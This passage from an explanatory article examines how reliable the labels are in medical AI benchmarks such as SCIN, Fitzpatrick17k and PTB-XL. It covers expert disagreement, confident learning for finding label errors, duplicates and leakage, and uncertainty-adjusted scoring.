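SCIN keeps the cases that dermatologists could not diagnose and marks them as ungradable. The field list in JackSparrow008's *SCIN Dataset*, a public copy of the data, shows that each dermatologist's judgment of gradability has its own field, unlike the diagnoses. Google Research warns that 48 cases are marked as gradable but have no condition label, because more than one condition was present. A scoring program that treats a blank label as "healthy skin" would mislabel these cases.

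Dermatologists often disagreed about whether a case was gradable. Engel (2026), in *Beyond Blur*, used these votes to test software that screens out unusable photographs. After setting aside 132 cases to train part of the software, Engel had 688 cases with three votes, and the dermatologists were split on 331 of them. The number of gradable cases depends heavily on how many votes a researcher requires:

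| Dermatologists who must consider the case gradable | Gradable cases out of 688 |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 643 (93%) |
| At least two of three | 543 (79%) |
| All three | 312 (45%) |

The most lenient row matches the 93% that Ward and colleagues report for submissions with three readers and full background information, so they probably counted a case as diagnosable if any one of the three readers could offer a diagnosis. If so, each of these cases had three chances to pass, and some of the gap between 93% and the 59% for a single reader without background information comes from the counting rule rather than from better information.

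Requiring all three votes, as Dolphin and Knowles did, gives a cleaner test but removes more than half of the cases with three readers. All three dermatologists thought they could diagnose the remaining cases from a photograph, so those cases are probably easier for AI systems too.

### Labels from atlases and clinics

The 16,577 images in Fitzpatrick17k came from two online dermatology atlases, 12,672 from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico, and kept the diagnoses the atlases had given them (Groh, 2021, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*). These diagnoses "are not known to be confirmed by a biopsy", and the dataset does not include the evidence for each one. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that dermatologists who checked 504 of the images judged 69.0% to be clearly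 diagnostic of the labelled disease and 3.4% to be mislabelled.

Unlike a dataset of patients, an atlas contains pictures that its editors chose to teach doctors what a disease looks like. Liu and colleagues warn that educational collections may over-represent typical cases, or unusually severe ones that led to a biopsy. A system that recognises textbook psoriasis could still perform poorly on a dim phone photograph of a mild case.

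PAD-UFES-20 is a Brazilian dataset of smartphone photographs of clinic patients, some of whom had biopsies. The biopsied patients' labels are a stronger reference standard than any in SCIN, but the dataset covers a much narrower range of conditions. According to a comparison by Ward and colleagues, 79% of the dataset is malignant or premalignant growths and the rest is benign growths, with no rashes or infections.

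Doctors take biopsies when they are worried about cancer, so it would be very hard to build a dataset that has many biopsies and also resembles the skin problems people search for on their phones. A high score on PAD-UFES-20 is better evidence that a system can recognise skin cancer, but almost no evidence about whether it can tell eczema from ringworm.

### When the crowd supplies the labels

Because dermatologists' time is expensive, researchers may want to ask the public for labels as well as pictures. Kentley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, using 248 images of moles and melanomas taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with a light. Participants were asked whether a particular visual feature, such as dots or blood vessels, was present, but not for a diagnosis.

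Twenty experts first looked for 31 detailed features, with five experts on each image. They agreed so poorly that the researchers merged the features into nine broad groups and kept the six reliable enough to use. The researchers counted a feature as present if at least three of the five experts had seen it, and absent if none had. Images on which only one or two had seen the feature had no agreed answer. The other images became the answer key for training and checking the crowd.

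The crowd then labelled the images through DiagnosUs, an app that turns the task into a competition, and produced 139,731 ratings. Seven dermatologists did the same task in the app. Kentley and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table gives median values.

| Feature | Between dermatologists | Between crowd members | Crowd members against the dermatologists' majority |
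|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Crowd members mostly agreed with the majority opinion of five dermatologists more than individual dermatologists agreed with each other. This doesn't make them better than dermatologists, because a majority opinion is less affected by individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any one person's.

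Vessels are the exception. Crowd members agreed with each other about vessels as well as the dermatologists agreed among themselves, but they agreed less well with the dermatologists' majority opinion. Kentley and colleagues conclude that the crowd's labels for vessels were repeatable but less accurate, and note that the app's tutorial left out several types of vessel. People who learn from the same incomplete tutorial can make the same mistakes, and adding more people trained the same way would not correct them.

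The study also gave the crowd favourable conditions. The researchers chose high-quality images that showed the features clearly, and they discarded the ratings of anyone who got fewer than 83% of the check images right. Many of the "untrained" raters had medical training. Of the 190 users who gave their background, at least 60% were medical students, doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and two were dermatologists. Three of the researchers worked for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

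## Labels that are simply wrong

A label is wrong if competent readers would agree on a correction after a second look. For example, one PTB-XL tracing has a pacemaker label but shows no sign of a pacemaker, and anyone trained to read ECGs would delete that label.

The test works only for labels that came from someone reading the tracing or photograph. Some skin collections take their labels from biopsies, and Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* against correcting those labels by eye. A melanoma without pigment can look so unlike a typical melanoma that several dermatologists might agree that its correct label is wrong.

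Rereading a whole dataset takes a lot of expert time. At one minute per tracing, a cardiologist would need about 360 hours to reread PTB-XL. Researchers therefore often use software to pick the records that most need a second look.

### How confident learning picks suspects

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a common method for finding wrong labels. It starts with a model that gives each record a probability for every possible label. The model must not have been trained on the records it scores, because it could have memorised their labels, including the wrong ones.

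The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class among the records that have its label:

t_j = (1/n_j) × Σ p_j(x)

Here n_j is the number of records labelled j, and p_j(x) is the model's probability that record x belongs to class j. The method flags a record as suspect if the model's probability for a class other than the stored label reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one. It then ranks the flagged records by the probability the model gives to the stored label, lowest first.

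In an invented example, the thresholds are 0.90 for sinus rhythm, 0.80 for atrial fibrillation and 0.60 for atrial flutter, in which the upper chambers beat very fast but regularly. All four tracings are labeled "atrial fibrillation".

| Tracing | Sinus rhythm | Fibrillation | Flutter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Suspect, probably flutter |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Not counted |
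| C | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Suspect, probably sinus rhythm |
| D | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | Label accepted |

A reviewer would look at C first and then A. The model also predicts flutter for B, but with less confidence than usual for that class, so the method does not flag B. Separate thresholds for each class are useful because models are often less confident about some classes than others.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions. They assume, for example, that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, which would make a clear flutter tracing just as likely as an unclear one to be labelled fibrillation. Doctors presumably make more mistakes on unclear tracings, so the proof offers limited reassurance about medical data.

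### Rhythm labels in PTB-XL

In *Automated Identification of Label Errors in Large Electrocardiogram Datasets*, Doggart, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) used confident learning to look for errors in PTB-XL's rhythm labels. They built a neural network to recognise seven rhythms, using 368,202 ECGs from the private database of PulseAI, a company that employed three of the five researchers. The method flagged 515 of PTB-XL's 21,837 tracings (2.36%) as possibly mislabelled.

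Two experienced readers then reviewed the 200 most suspicious tracings. They could see both the stored label and the suggested one. They agreed on 190 and sent the other ten to an outside cardiologist.

| Stored rhythm label | Tracings | Suggested label was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 122 | 118 |
| Missing | 36 | 30 |
| Correct | 42 | 8 |

In the eight cases where both were correct, PTB-XL had more than one rhythm label and the extra one was wrong.

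The stored label was therefore wrong or missing in 158 of the 200 tracings, or 79%. Most of the corrections involved fibrillation and flutter. Before the review, 124 tracings were labelled fibrillation and two were labelled flutter. Afterwards, 40 were labelled fibrillation and 90 flutter. The researchers print five of the mislabelled tracings and argue that anyone with ECG training could classify them easily, so at least some of the mistakes are clear errors rather than borderline cases.

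Doggart and colleagues estimate that 1.86% of PTB-XL's rhythm labels are wrong, assuming that 79% of the 515 tracings their method flagged are mislabeled. The 79% is probably too high, because the 315 flagged tracings that nobody reviewed were the less suspicious ones. If none of those were mislabeled, the rate would be 0.72%. But the estimate leaves out any errors among the 21,322 unflagged tracings, so the true rate could be higher than 1.86%. It also covers only rhythm, and the researchers expect more errors among subtler findings.

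### Disagreement with a model

Confident learning flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, but those predictions may be wrong. In 34 of the 200 reviewed cases, the stored label was correct and the network's suggested label was not.

Which labels are flagged as possible errors also depends on the model. In an earlier abstract of the same study, Doggart and Kennedy used a network trained on 34,703 ECGs to recognise six rhythms, and it flagged 767 tracings in the same dataset. Reviewers confirmed 61 of the top 100, and 25 of those were too noisy to read. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar problem with small pictures of everyday objects, where the errors flagged by confident learning did not match well with the ones people recognised.

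Agreement among several models doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) collected magnified skin images that all its neural networks misclassified, and compared dermatologists' diagnoses with the stored labels. As its subtitle indicates, the paper attributes the problem to ambiguity in the images.

Human review answers the objection for the records that people check, because the model only flags possible errors and the reviewers decide. Review can't catch errors that the model never flagged. That could be a problem here because PulseAI's labels, like many of PTB-XL's, came from doctors checking a machine's interpretation. If doctors in both places tended to accept the same machine mistakes, the network would have learned those mistakes too.

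The reviewers also saw the suggested label, which may have swayed them. For *Robustness of Residual Network in Predicting PR Interval Trained using Noisy Labels*, by contrast, a heart-rhythm specialist did a blinded review of 200 ECGs from the University of Michigan. Based on that review, an estimated 4% or so of the stored PR intervals (the delay between the start of the P wave and the QRS complex) were wrong, some by as much as half a second. The dataset and the kind of label both differ from PTB-XL's, so the 4% is weak evidence about errors in PTB-XL.

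Two more recent checks of PTB-XL are harder to interpret. The first, *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), concerns a condition in which the heart has an extra electrical connection between its upper and lower chambers. Of the study's 57 PTB-XL tracings with this label, 44 had no recorded human validation. If many of those 44 labels were wrong, a good detector should have failed to flag a larger share of them than of the validated tracings. It failed to flag 9 of the 44 (20%) and 5 of the 13 validated ones (38%), a difference that could easily be chance. The numbers are too small to rule out a few errors, but the result suggests that unchecked labels are often correct.

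The other check used software described in *Detecting and Correcting Electrocardiogram Limb-Lead Electrode Swapping via Deep Learning*, which flagged 4.34% of PTB-XL tracings, or about 950, as possibly recorded with the limb electrodes in the wrong places. Swapping the two arm electrodes turns lead I upside down, which can mislead a person or an AI system about the patient. But the software was 97% accurate on its own validation data, so false alarms could account for a large share of the 950.

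### Tracings that PTB-XL stored twice

Duplicate tracings in the original release of PTB-XL also provide an accidental test of its labels that doesn't depend on any model. The copies sometimes had different labels. Wagner and colleagues list all the duplicates, 34 pairs and two sets of three, in the changelog for version 1.0.3.

The labels differed in 15 of the 34 pairs (44%) and in one of the two triplets. Some examples:

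| Change | First copy | Second copy | Codes kept after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Left ventricular hypertrophy, ischaemia (signs of poor blood supply) | Left ventricular hypertrophy | Left ventricular hypertrophy |
| 5 | Inferior infarction, with a likelihood value of 15 | Non-specific ST change | No diagnosis |
| 17 | Ischaemia in two regions | Subendocardial injury in the same two regions | No diagnosis |
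| 21 | Non-specific ST change, extra beats | Normal ECG | No diagnosis |

The actual error rate is far below 44%, because a pair counts as different if any code or likelihood value differs. In one pair, the copies disagree about infarction only in its likelihood value, which is 15 in one and 50 in the other. If we group the codes into the five superclasses, nine of the 15 pairs still differ. Many of those differences involve slight changes in the ST segment or T wave, which readers might still disagree about after a second look. Disagreements about extra beats are more likely to be plain errors, since a tracing usually shows clearly whether extra beats are present. In three pairs, only one copy has a code for them.

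The sample is also small, and it probably isn't random, because the duplicates' record numbers cluster in short runs. The changelog doesn't show who labelled each copy. Where the labels match, someone may have copied the label along with the tracing, so a match isn't necessarily evidence of a second reading.

Wagner and colleagues merged conflicting labels by keeping only the codes that every copy shared, with the lowest likelihood value. This cautious method can discard real findings. In Change 17, the clearest case, one copy had an "ischaemia" label (ST/T superclass) and the other an "injury" label (infarction superclass) for the same parts of the heart. The merged record has only sinus rhythm, so a scoring program could mark a system wrong for reporting either abnormality.

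Duplicates can also cause leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data. PTB-XL assigns all of a patient's recordings to the same fold, which should have prevented this, but in 16 of the 34 pairs the copies were in different folds. Some copies had presumably been filed under different patient numbers, since the dataset's patient count fell by 16 when the duplicates were removed.

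Only three duplicate pairs had one copy in the test fold and the other in a training fold. In two of them the labels differed, so a system that had memorised the training label would have lost credit on the test copy. Wagner and colleagues removed all three test copies. Because the test fold has about 2,200 tracings, the effect on scores from before the removal must have been tiny.

### Wrong labels in Fitzpatrick17k

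Some label errors in skin datasets are copying mistakes. *GIST* (2023), which used a 40-disease subset of Fitzpatrick17k, reports that several images had a different diagnosis in the dataset than on the atlas website they came from. One image showed a Sister Mary Joseph's nodule, a spread of internal cancer to the navel, but the dataset labelled it "stasis edema", a swelling from poor circulation. *GIST* found wrong labels on 34 of the 306 images in its test set (11%), and in all 34 cases the correct disease was not among the 40 in the subset.

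Dermatologists found a lower rate of wrong labels, 3.4%, in Groh's check of a random sample from the whole dataset. Another 19.2% of the images were "potentially diagnostic", meaning the label could be right but the patient would need further tests. A further 6.3% resembled the labelled disease but were not clearly diagnostic.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, estimated a figure almost ten times higher, with 5,346 images, or 32% of the dataset, wrongly labelled. They recruited 933 people through the DiagnosUs app to judge whether each image's label was "clearly wrong", and told them to answer no if the label was unlikely but possible. A statistical model combined about ten votes per image, giving more weight to people who seemed more skilled.

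The 32% is a weak estimate of the rate of plain error. Three dermatologists answered the same question for 400 images, and their majority answer matched the crowd's on only 67%. The researchers chose those images to include many doubtful ones, so the match across the whole dataset may be better. But the dermatologists didn't agree well with each other either. Their agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.42, compared with 0.91 when they judged whether two images were duplicates.

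In Groh's check, 31% of the images were not clearly diagnostic. This is close to the crowd's 32%, which may be a coincidence but suggests that the crowd called many labels "clearly wrong" that a dermatologist would call unproven. The true rate of plain errors is probably well below 32%, but it could be above 3.4%, a figure based on about 17 images.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether software could find the labels that the crowd had rejected. Confident learning had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than random guessing, and the best method reached only 0.58. The contrast with PTB-XL is probably due in part to the models. Doggart and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds of thousands of ECGs, while Gröger and colleagues used a simple classifier built on image features learned from everyday photographs, which also had to choose between 114 skin diseases instead of seven rhythms.

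### Duplicates and the scores after cleaning

Fitzpatrick17k has far more duplicates than PTB-XL. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* reports that software found 1,425 pairs of extremely similar images, and a human reviewer confirmed that 1,402 were duplicates. Many were crops, mirror images or smaller copies of the same photograph. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses. Some of these may not be real contradictions, because the dataset's categories overlap. For example, it has separate labels for basal cell carcinoma and one of its subtypes.

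The researchers deleted every copy when the diagnoses or skin-tone labels conflicted, and otherwise kept one. They also removed pictures of plants, animals and medical scans. This left 11,394 of the 16,577 images. They then trained new networks and compared their accuracy with Groh's original results:

| Images used for testing | Original dataset | Cleaned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by a dermatologist | 26.7% | 4.65% |
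| Random sample | 20.2% | 24.05% |
| All from Atlas Dermatologico | 27.4% | 16.62% |
| All from DermaAmin | 11.4% | 5.16% |

The falls do not reliably show how much duplicates had inflated the scores, although the researchers partly read them that way. Accuracy on the random sample rose, and the researchers acknowledge that the two columns are not directly comparable. Cleaning changed the training images as well as the test images, and the new networks used different settings. The original study also had no separate test set, so Groh chose the best version of each network using the same images that produced its final score, which tends to inflate that score.

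The 4.65% accuracy in the first row is especially odd, because it means 10 correct answers out of 215 on images that a dermatologist had found clear. Duplicates alone can hardly explain why those images were so much harder than a random sample.

Scores from before and after a dataset is corrected can be hard to compare, as DermaMNIST shows. DermaMNIST is a shrunken version of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 magnified skin images of only 7,470 lesions. Its makers didn't keep images of the same lesion together when they split the collection, so some lesions appeared in both the training and test sets. To stop this leakage, researchers moved 778 of the 2,005 test images into the training set. One standard network's accuracy then rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, although fixing leakage should lower a score. The network had more images to learn from and a different, smaller test, so leakage could still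 have inflated the old score.

Gröger and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison, because they changed only the test images. They scored two existing skin-cancer systems, trained on other data, before and after removing duplicates and irrelevant pictures from several small test sets. The largest fall in AUROC was one percentage point, for one system on a dataset of 656 images, and most changes were close to zero. These collections were already well curated, and duplicates made up less than 3% of each.

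The researchers left suspected label errors in place, partly because some labels came from biopsies. The number of suspected errors also depended heavily on how many experts had to agree. In the dataset of 656 images, all three experts judged eight labels wrong, while at least two judged 43 wrong.

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short code, called a hash, from each file and look for matches. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) used this method on 71,035 images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a major source of skin-cancer images, and removed 1,053 of them. The paper's claim that this "eliminates the risk of data leakage" is too strong, because cropping or resizing a photograph changes its hash. Every image in Fitzpatrick17k has a different hash, so the same check would have found no duplicates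 there.

*LENS-GRF* (2026) reports identical files in different partitions of ACNE04, a collection of acne photographs, and warns that a hash check can't detect cropped copies or several photographs of one person. The researchers left the duplicates in to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. This is a common compromise, but it preserves any advantage the duplicates gave.

No comparable recheck of SCIN's labels seems to have been published, so nobody knows how many are wrong. Dermatologists could get a first estimate by rereading 300 random cases without seeing the stored labels. If they agreed that 5% of the labels were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

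## Cases on which competent doctors disagree

If dermatologists reread 300 SCIN photographs, they would probably find some labels that were plainly wrong and many more that they could not agree on. Studies in which several doctors read the same records give an idea of how common such disagreement is.

### How often readers agree

A simple percentage can make readers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two cardiologists each diagnose atrial fibrillation in five of 100 tracings, but only two of their choices are the same. They still agree on 94 tracings, because neither of them saw fibrillation in 92. Two people who each picked five tracings at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the readers closed:

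kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two readers. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad, 2025) reports an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 for CODE Test, a public set of 827 ECGs that six clinicians read independently. The readers disagreed on 12.6% of the tracings, or about 104.

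That is good agreement, but the task was fairly easy because the clinicians looked for only six common conditions, whereas PTB-XL has 71 codes. The three physicians who read schoolchildren's ECGs looked for a wider range of abnormalities and agreed on only 71% of the ECGs.

Agreement also varied a lot between conditions. For atrial fibrillation and first-degree atrioventricular block (a delay in the signal between the upper and lower chambers), disagreements far outnumbered agreements. This is surprising for fibrillation, because a clean tracing contains most of the evidence for it. But the six readers were three cardiologists, two residents and a medical student, so some of the disagreements were probably mistakes by the less experienced readers.

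Dermatologists seem to agree much less. Dolphin and Knowles compared each dermatologist with the other two on the 78 SCIN cases where they could separate the three opinions. They then replaced that dermatologist with an AI system limited to the same number of diagnoses. The table gives the results for the dermatologists and for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best of three inexpensive general-purpose models, when it was given only the photographs.

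| What counted as agreement | Dermatologist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| The first choice is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| At least one diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| The first choice is the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% |

The system's score of 29% is as good as a dermatologist's here, though it would look very poor if we took the label as the truth. On the two looser measures, the system did slightly worse than the dermatologists.

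The 28.6% is probably lower than dermatologists' usual rate of agreement. These cases were harder than average, and the method for separating the opinions may have given some diagnoses to the wrong person. SCIN also has separate categories for the same kind of fungal infection on the body, groin and feet, so dermatologists who both diagnose that infection can still be counted as disagreeing. And if the two colleagues put different conditions first and share no diagnoses, their first choices tie and an arbitrary rule picks one. The 58% agreement that Liu and colleagues found between pairs of dermatologists is probably more typical.

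### Doubt about the case and doubt about the readers

Two dermatologists can disagree because the photograph fits both of their diagnoses, or because one of them was careless. Stutz and colleagues call the first problem inherent uncertainty, which remains however good the readers are because the record does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. The second is annotation uncertainty, which comes from having few or unreliable readers and would shrink with more or better ones.

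A single label doesn't show how much the dermatologists agreed. If all three name acne, the label is "acne". If they are almost evenly split between eczema and ringworm, the label is whichever came out slightly ahead, and a scoring program treats it as just as certain as the acne label.

Stutz and colleagues instead assume that the best answer for a photograph is a set of probabilities, such as 70% eczema and 30% ringworm. Inherent uncertainty is how spread out those probabilities are. Annotation uncertainty is how unsure we are about the probabilities, because we infer them from only a few opinions. Their method generates many sets of probabilities consistent with the opinions, then scores the AI system against each set.

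Two dermatologists might diagnose a red, itchy patch on a wrist as an allergic reaction, while a third diagnoses irritation from soap. If the label is set by majority vote, it will be "allergic reaction". A system that gives this answer gets full credit, and one that answers "irritation" gets none.

To use a distribution, we start from the readers' shares, 2/3 for allergy and 1/3 for irritation. One of the two models that Stutz and colleagues use draws possible probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of numbers that sum to 1:

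probabilities ~ Dirichlet(γ × shares)

The number γ, called the reliability, represents how much we trust the readers. A larger γ keeps the draws closer to the observed shares. If we set γ to 3, so that each reader counts as one vote, allergy is the more probable condition in 75% of the draws. The system that answers "allergic reaction" therefore scores 0.75 on this case, and the one that answers "irritation" scores 0.25.

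| Scoring method | Score for "allergic reaction" | Score for "irritation" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Distribution, 3 readers split 2 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Distribution, 30 readers split 20 to 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The last row, with γ raised to 30, shows the difference between the two kinds of doubt. With thirty readers we can be fairly sure that most dermatologists would say "allergic reaction", so annotation uncertainty has almost disappeared. But a third of them still favour irritation, and the photograph is no clearer. The score of 0.97 barely reflects this remaining doubt, because it depends only on which condition comes first in each draw. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer other measures that include conditions further down the list.

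They define annotation certainty as the share of draws in which the most frequent leading condition comes first, here 0.75 with three readers. To calculate uncertainty-adjusted top-k accuracy for a whole dataset, they check whether each draw's leading condition is among the system's first k answers, then average over all draws and cases. If every draw for a case has the same leading condition, the result is ordinary top-k accuracy.

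### A melanoma that lost the vote

Stutz and colleagues used a private collection of photographs from Liu and colleagues, with 419 possible conditions and the ranked opinions that SCIN's labelling method later copied. In one of the cases, six dermatologists gave these opinions about a growth:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Lower choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma, then melanoma |
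| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma and bruising (tied) |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag (tied) | None |
| 5 | Melanoma | None |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma, then ordinary mole |

Five of the six dermatologists who reviewed one SCIN case listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. SCIN's weighting rule still scores haemangioma higher, at 3.11 to 2.81, because more of the dermatologists put it first.

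Stutz and colleagues compared two AI systems on this case. System A answered atypical mole, haemangioma and ordinary mole, and System B answered haemangioma, ordinary mole and melanoma. Under ordinary top-3 scoring, both are right because both include haemangioma, even though A left out the cancer, melanoma.

The adjusted scores separate A from B. The Dirichlet model gives A 0.52 and B 0.99. The team's other model, Plackett–Luce, treats each dermatologist's list as a series of picks in which more plausible conditions tend to come earlier, and it gives A 0.70 and B 1. Both models use the same opinions, so A's two scores differ only because of the choice of model.

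### What happened to the scores

The team scored four AI systems on the whole test set, with 1,000 draws per case. For at least a quarter of the cases, the annotation certainty was well below 1, so the top diagnosis was in real doubt. At a medium level of trust in the readers, a system's top-3 accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, which is more than the improvement many papers report.

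The systems did far worse, and their ranking against each other changed, when they had to name exactly the same two or three leading conditions as each draw, in any order. Average overlap is a more lenient measure that gives partial credit. Suppose a system ranks haemangioma first, ordinary mole second and melanoma third, and a draw has the last two the other way round. The top answers match completely, the top two match by half and the top three match completely, so the score is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.83.

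In the 2025 revision of the paper, Stutz and colleagues conclude that the usual method "severely over-estimates performance". The size of the overestimate depends on γ, which represents trust in the readers. Nobody can measure γ, so the team reports results for a range of values. With unlimited trust, the adjusted score equals the ordinary one, and it falls as trust declines. The four systems were also trained on labels made with the usual weighting rule, which presumably helped them match that rule's top choice.

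A fixed label can also make a system look more cautious than it is. Some systems return a list of diagnoses long enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) used voted labels to set that probability at 72%, but the lists' coverage of the experts' own diagnoses fell short of that target by 10% on average.

Asking more dermatologists might not resolve much of the disagreement. Stutz and colleagues reviewed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreements to inconclusive images or missing information and only a few to mistakes by the doctors who had read the images. The review was informal and involved only two people, but if they were right, most of the doubt is inherent in the images and information available.

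### Hedged and disputed ECG labels

The same analysis isn't possible with PTB-XL, because it doesn't have several independent opinions on each tracing. Its likelihood values come from the wording of the report, so they reflect only how much one cardiologist hedged. A diagnosis stated confidently gets a likelihood of 100 even if all of that cardiologist's colleagues would disagree with it.

The values were somewhat related to how hard the tracings were for AI systems in 2020, since the networks' predictions in the benchmark study usually varied less on tracings with higher values. But Strodthoff and colleagues called this an initial experiment. They judged the trend from a plot, gave no number for its strength, and skipped an optional training step that may improve such estimates of uncertainty.

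Asking a model how confident it is may work less well. On 318 SCIN cases, the three models that Dolphin and Knowles tested rated their confidence in their first diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average, with little variation. These ratings correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18), so they were about the same for easy and hard cases.

Rahmani and colleagues asked whether AI systems could learn from disputed ECG labels without anyone settling the disputes first. They used partial label learning, in which each training record has a set of candidate labels that includes the right one. Suppose one reader diagnoses atrial fibrillation and another diagnoses sinus tachycardia, a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. The PRODEN method starts by giving each label half the weight. If the network then gives fibrillation a probability of 0.6 and tachycardia 0.2, the weights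 become 0.75 and 0.25, and training continues. A simpler method, DNPL, trains the network to favour the two candidates over all other labels, without weighting one above the other.

The researchers compared nine such methods with ordinary training. For PTB-XL, they simulated disagreement by adding false labels to half of the training tracings in six ways. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. When the false labels were random, ordinary training scored 0.43 and PRODEN 0.64. When the false labels came from the same superclass as the stored label, which is closer to how doctors confuse diagnoses, ordinary training scored 0.61, PRODEN still scored 0.64, and three of the nine methods did worse than ordinary training.

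The results on the real disagreements in CODE Test are less convincing. DNPL scored 0.78 and ordinary training 0.71, but the ordinary score had a standard deviation of 0.13 over only three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Three methods again did worse than ordinary training. For atrial fibrillation, ordinary training and eight of the nine methods did no better than guessing. The small training set, about 660 tracings, may explain this just as well as the disagreements do.

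The researchers also used the disagreements only for training. Their answer key was one senior cardiologist's opinion for CODE Test and, for PTB-XL, the stored labels, which they treated as clean. A system that agreed with five of the six CODE Test readers would still lose credit if the sixth was the senior cardiologist.

### Must one label be right?

Many people would defend a single label on the grounds that a patient has one disease, whatever the doctors think. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

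1. Each rash or abnormal tracing has one underlying cause.
2. Each label names one such cause, and the borders between labels are definite.
3. So exactly one label is right for each record, and readers who chose another were mistaken.
4. An answer key should contain the right labels, so the makers of a dataset should settle disagreements and keep one label per record.

The assumption that correct and objective labels are available seems mostly sound for many rashes, although Cabitza (2026) describes it as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. Suppose a gardener has a round, itchy patch on the forearm that could be eczema, ringworm or a reaction to a plant. More than one diagnosis can be correct, because eczema can become infected, and some SCIN cases show more than one condition. Usually, though, the skin either contains a fungus or it doesn't. If it does, a dermatologist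 who diagnosed only eczema was wrong, however reasonable the diagnosis was.

At step 4, there is a right label, but the dermatologists can't tell from the photograph which one it is. If they settle the disagreement by a vote, the dataset contains their best guess without showing that it was a guess. A skin scraping could settle the matter for ringworm. For tumours of the pigment cells, even a tissue sample doesn't always settle it. Pathologists agreed completely on only 53.5% of 792 cases in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025).

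For some ECG findings, the argument fails earlier, because the second premise is true only by convention. Cardiologists diagnose first-degree atrioventricular block when the PR interval is longer than 200 milliseconds, a convenient cutoff equal to five small squares on standard ECG paper. A patient at 204 milliseconds gets the label but has no disease that a patient at 196 lacks.

To measure the interval, a reader has to judge where a shallow P wave begins, and moving that point by a quarter of a small square changes the result by 10 milliseconds. This may be part of the reason the CODE Test readers disagreed so often about this condition. We could still say that one label is right, because the interval is either above 200 milliseconds or it isn't. An agreed method of measurement would help readers decide which, since further tests on the patient would not.

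Other findings have no clear numeric cutoff. Some PTB-XL tracings, for example, have a code for a slight, harmless conduction disturbance alongside "normal ECG". Whether a cardiologist adds that code depends largely on reporting habits, so two cardiologists could agree about everything on the tracing and still write different labels.

### Scoring what the record can support

One reply is to score a system on how well it uses the record, since neither a doctor nor a machine can extract information that isn't there. *Embracing Uncertainty*, a brief from the US health-care quality agency AHRQ, argues that some doubt would remain even with the best evidence and a perfectly informed doctor. Cahan (2016), in *Diagnosis is driven by probabilistic reasoning*, argues that trying to remove all doubt costs too much and can harm patients, and that doctors should work with explicit probabilities instead.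 A good answer to the gardener's photograph would then be "probably eczema, possibly ringworm, so check a skin scraping".

Single labels also limit how well anyone can score. If a photograph fits two conditions equally well, even a perfect reader will name the labelled one first only half the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A low score on such cases is therefore weak evidence that the reader lacks skill.

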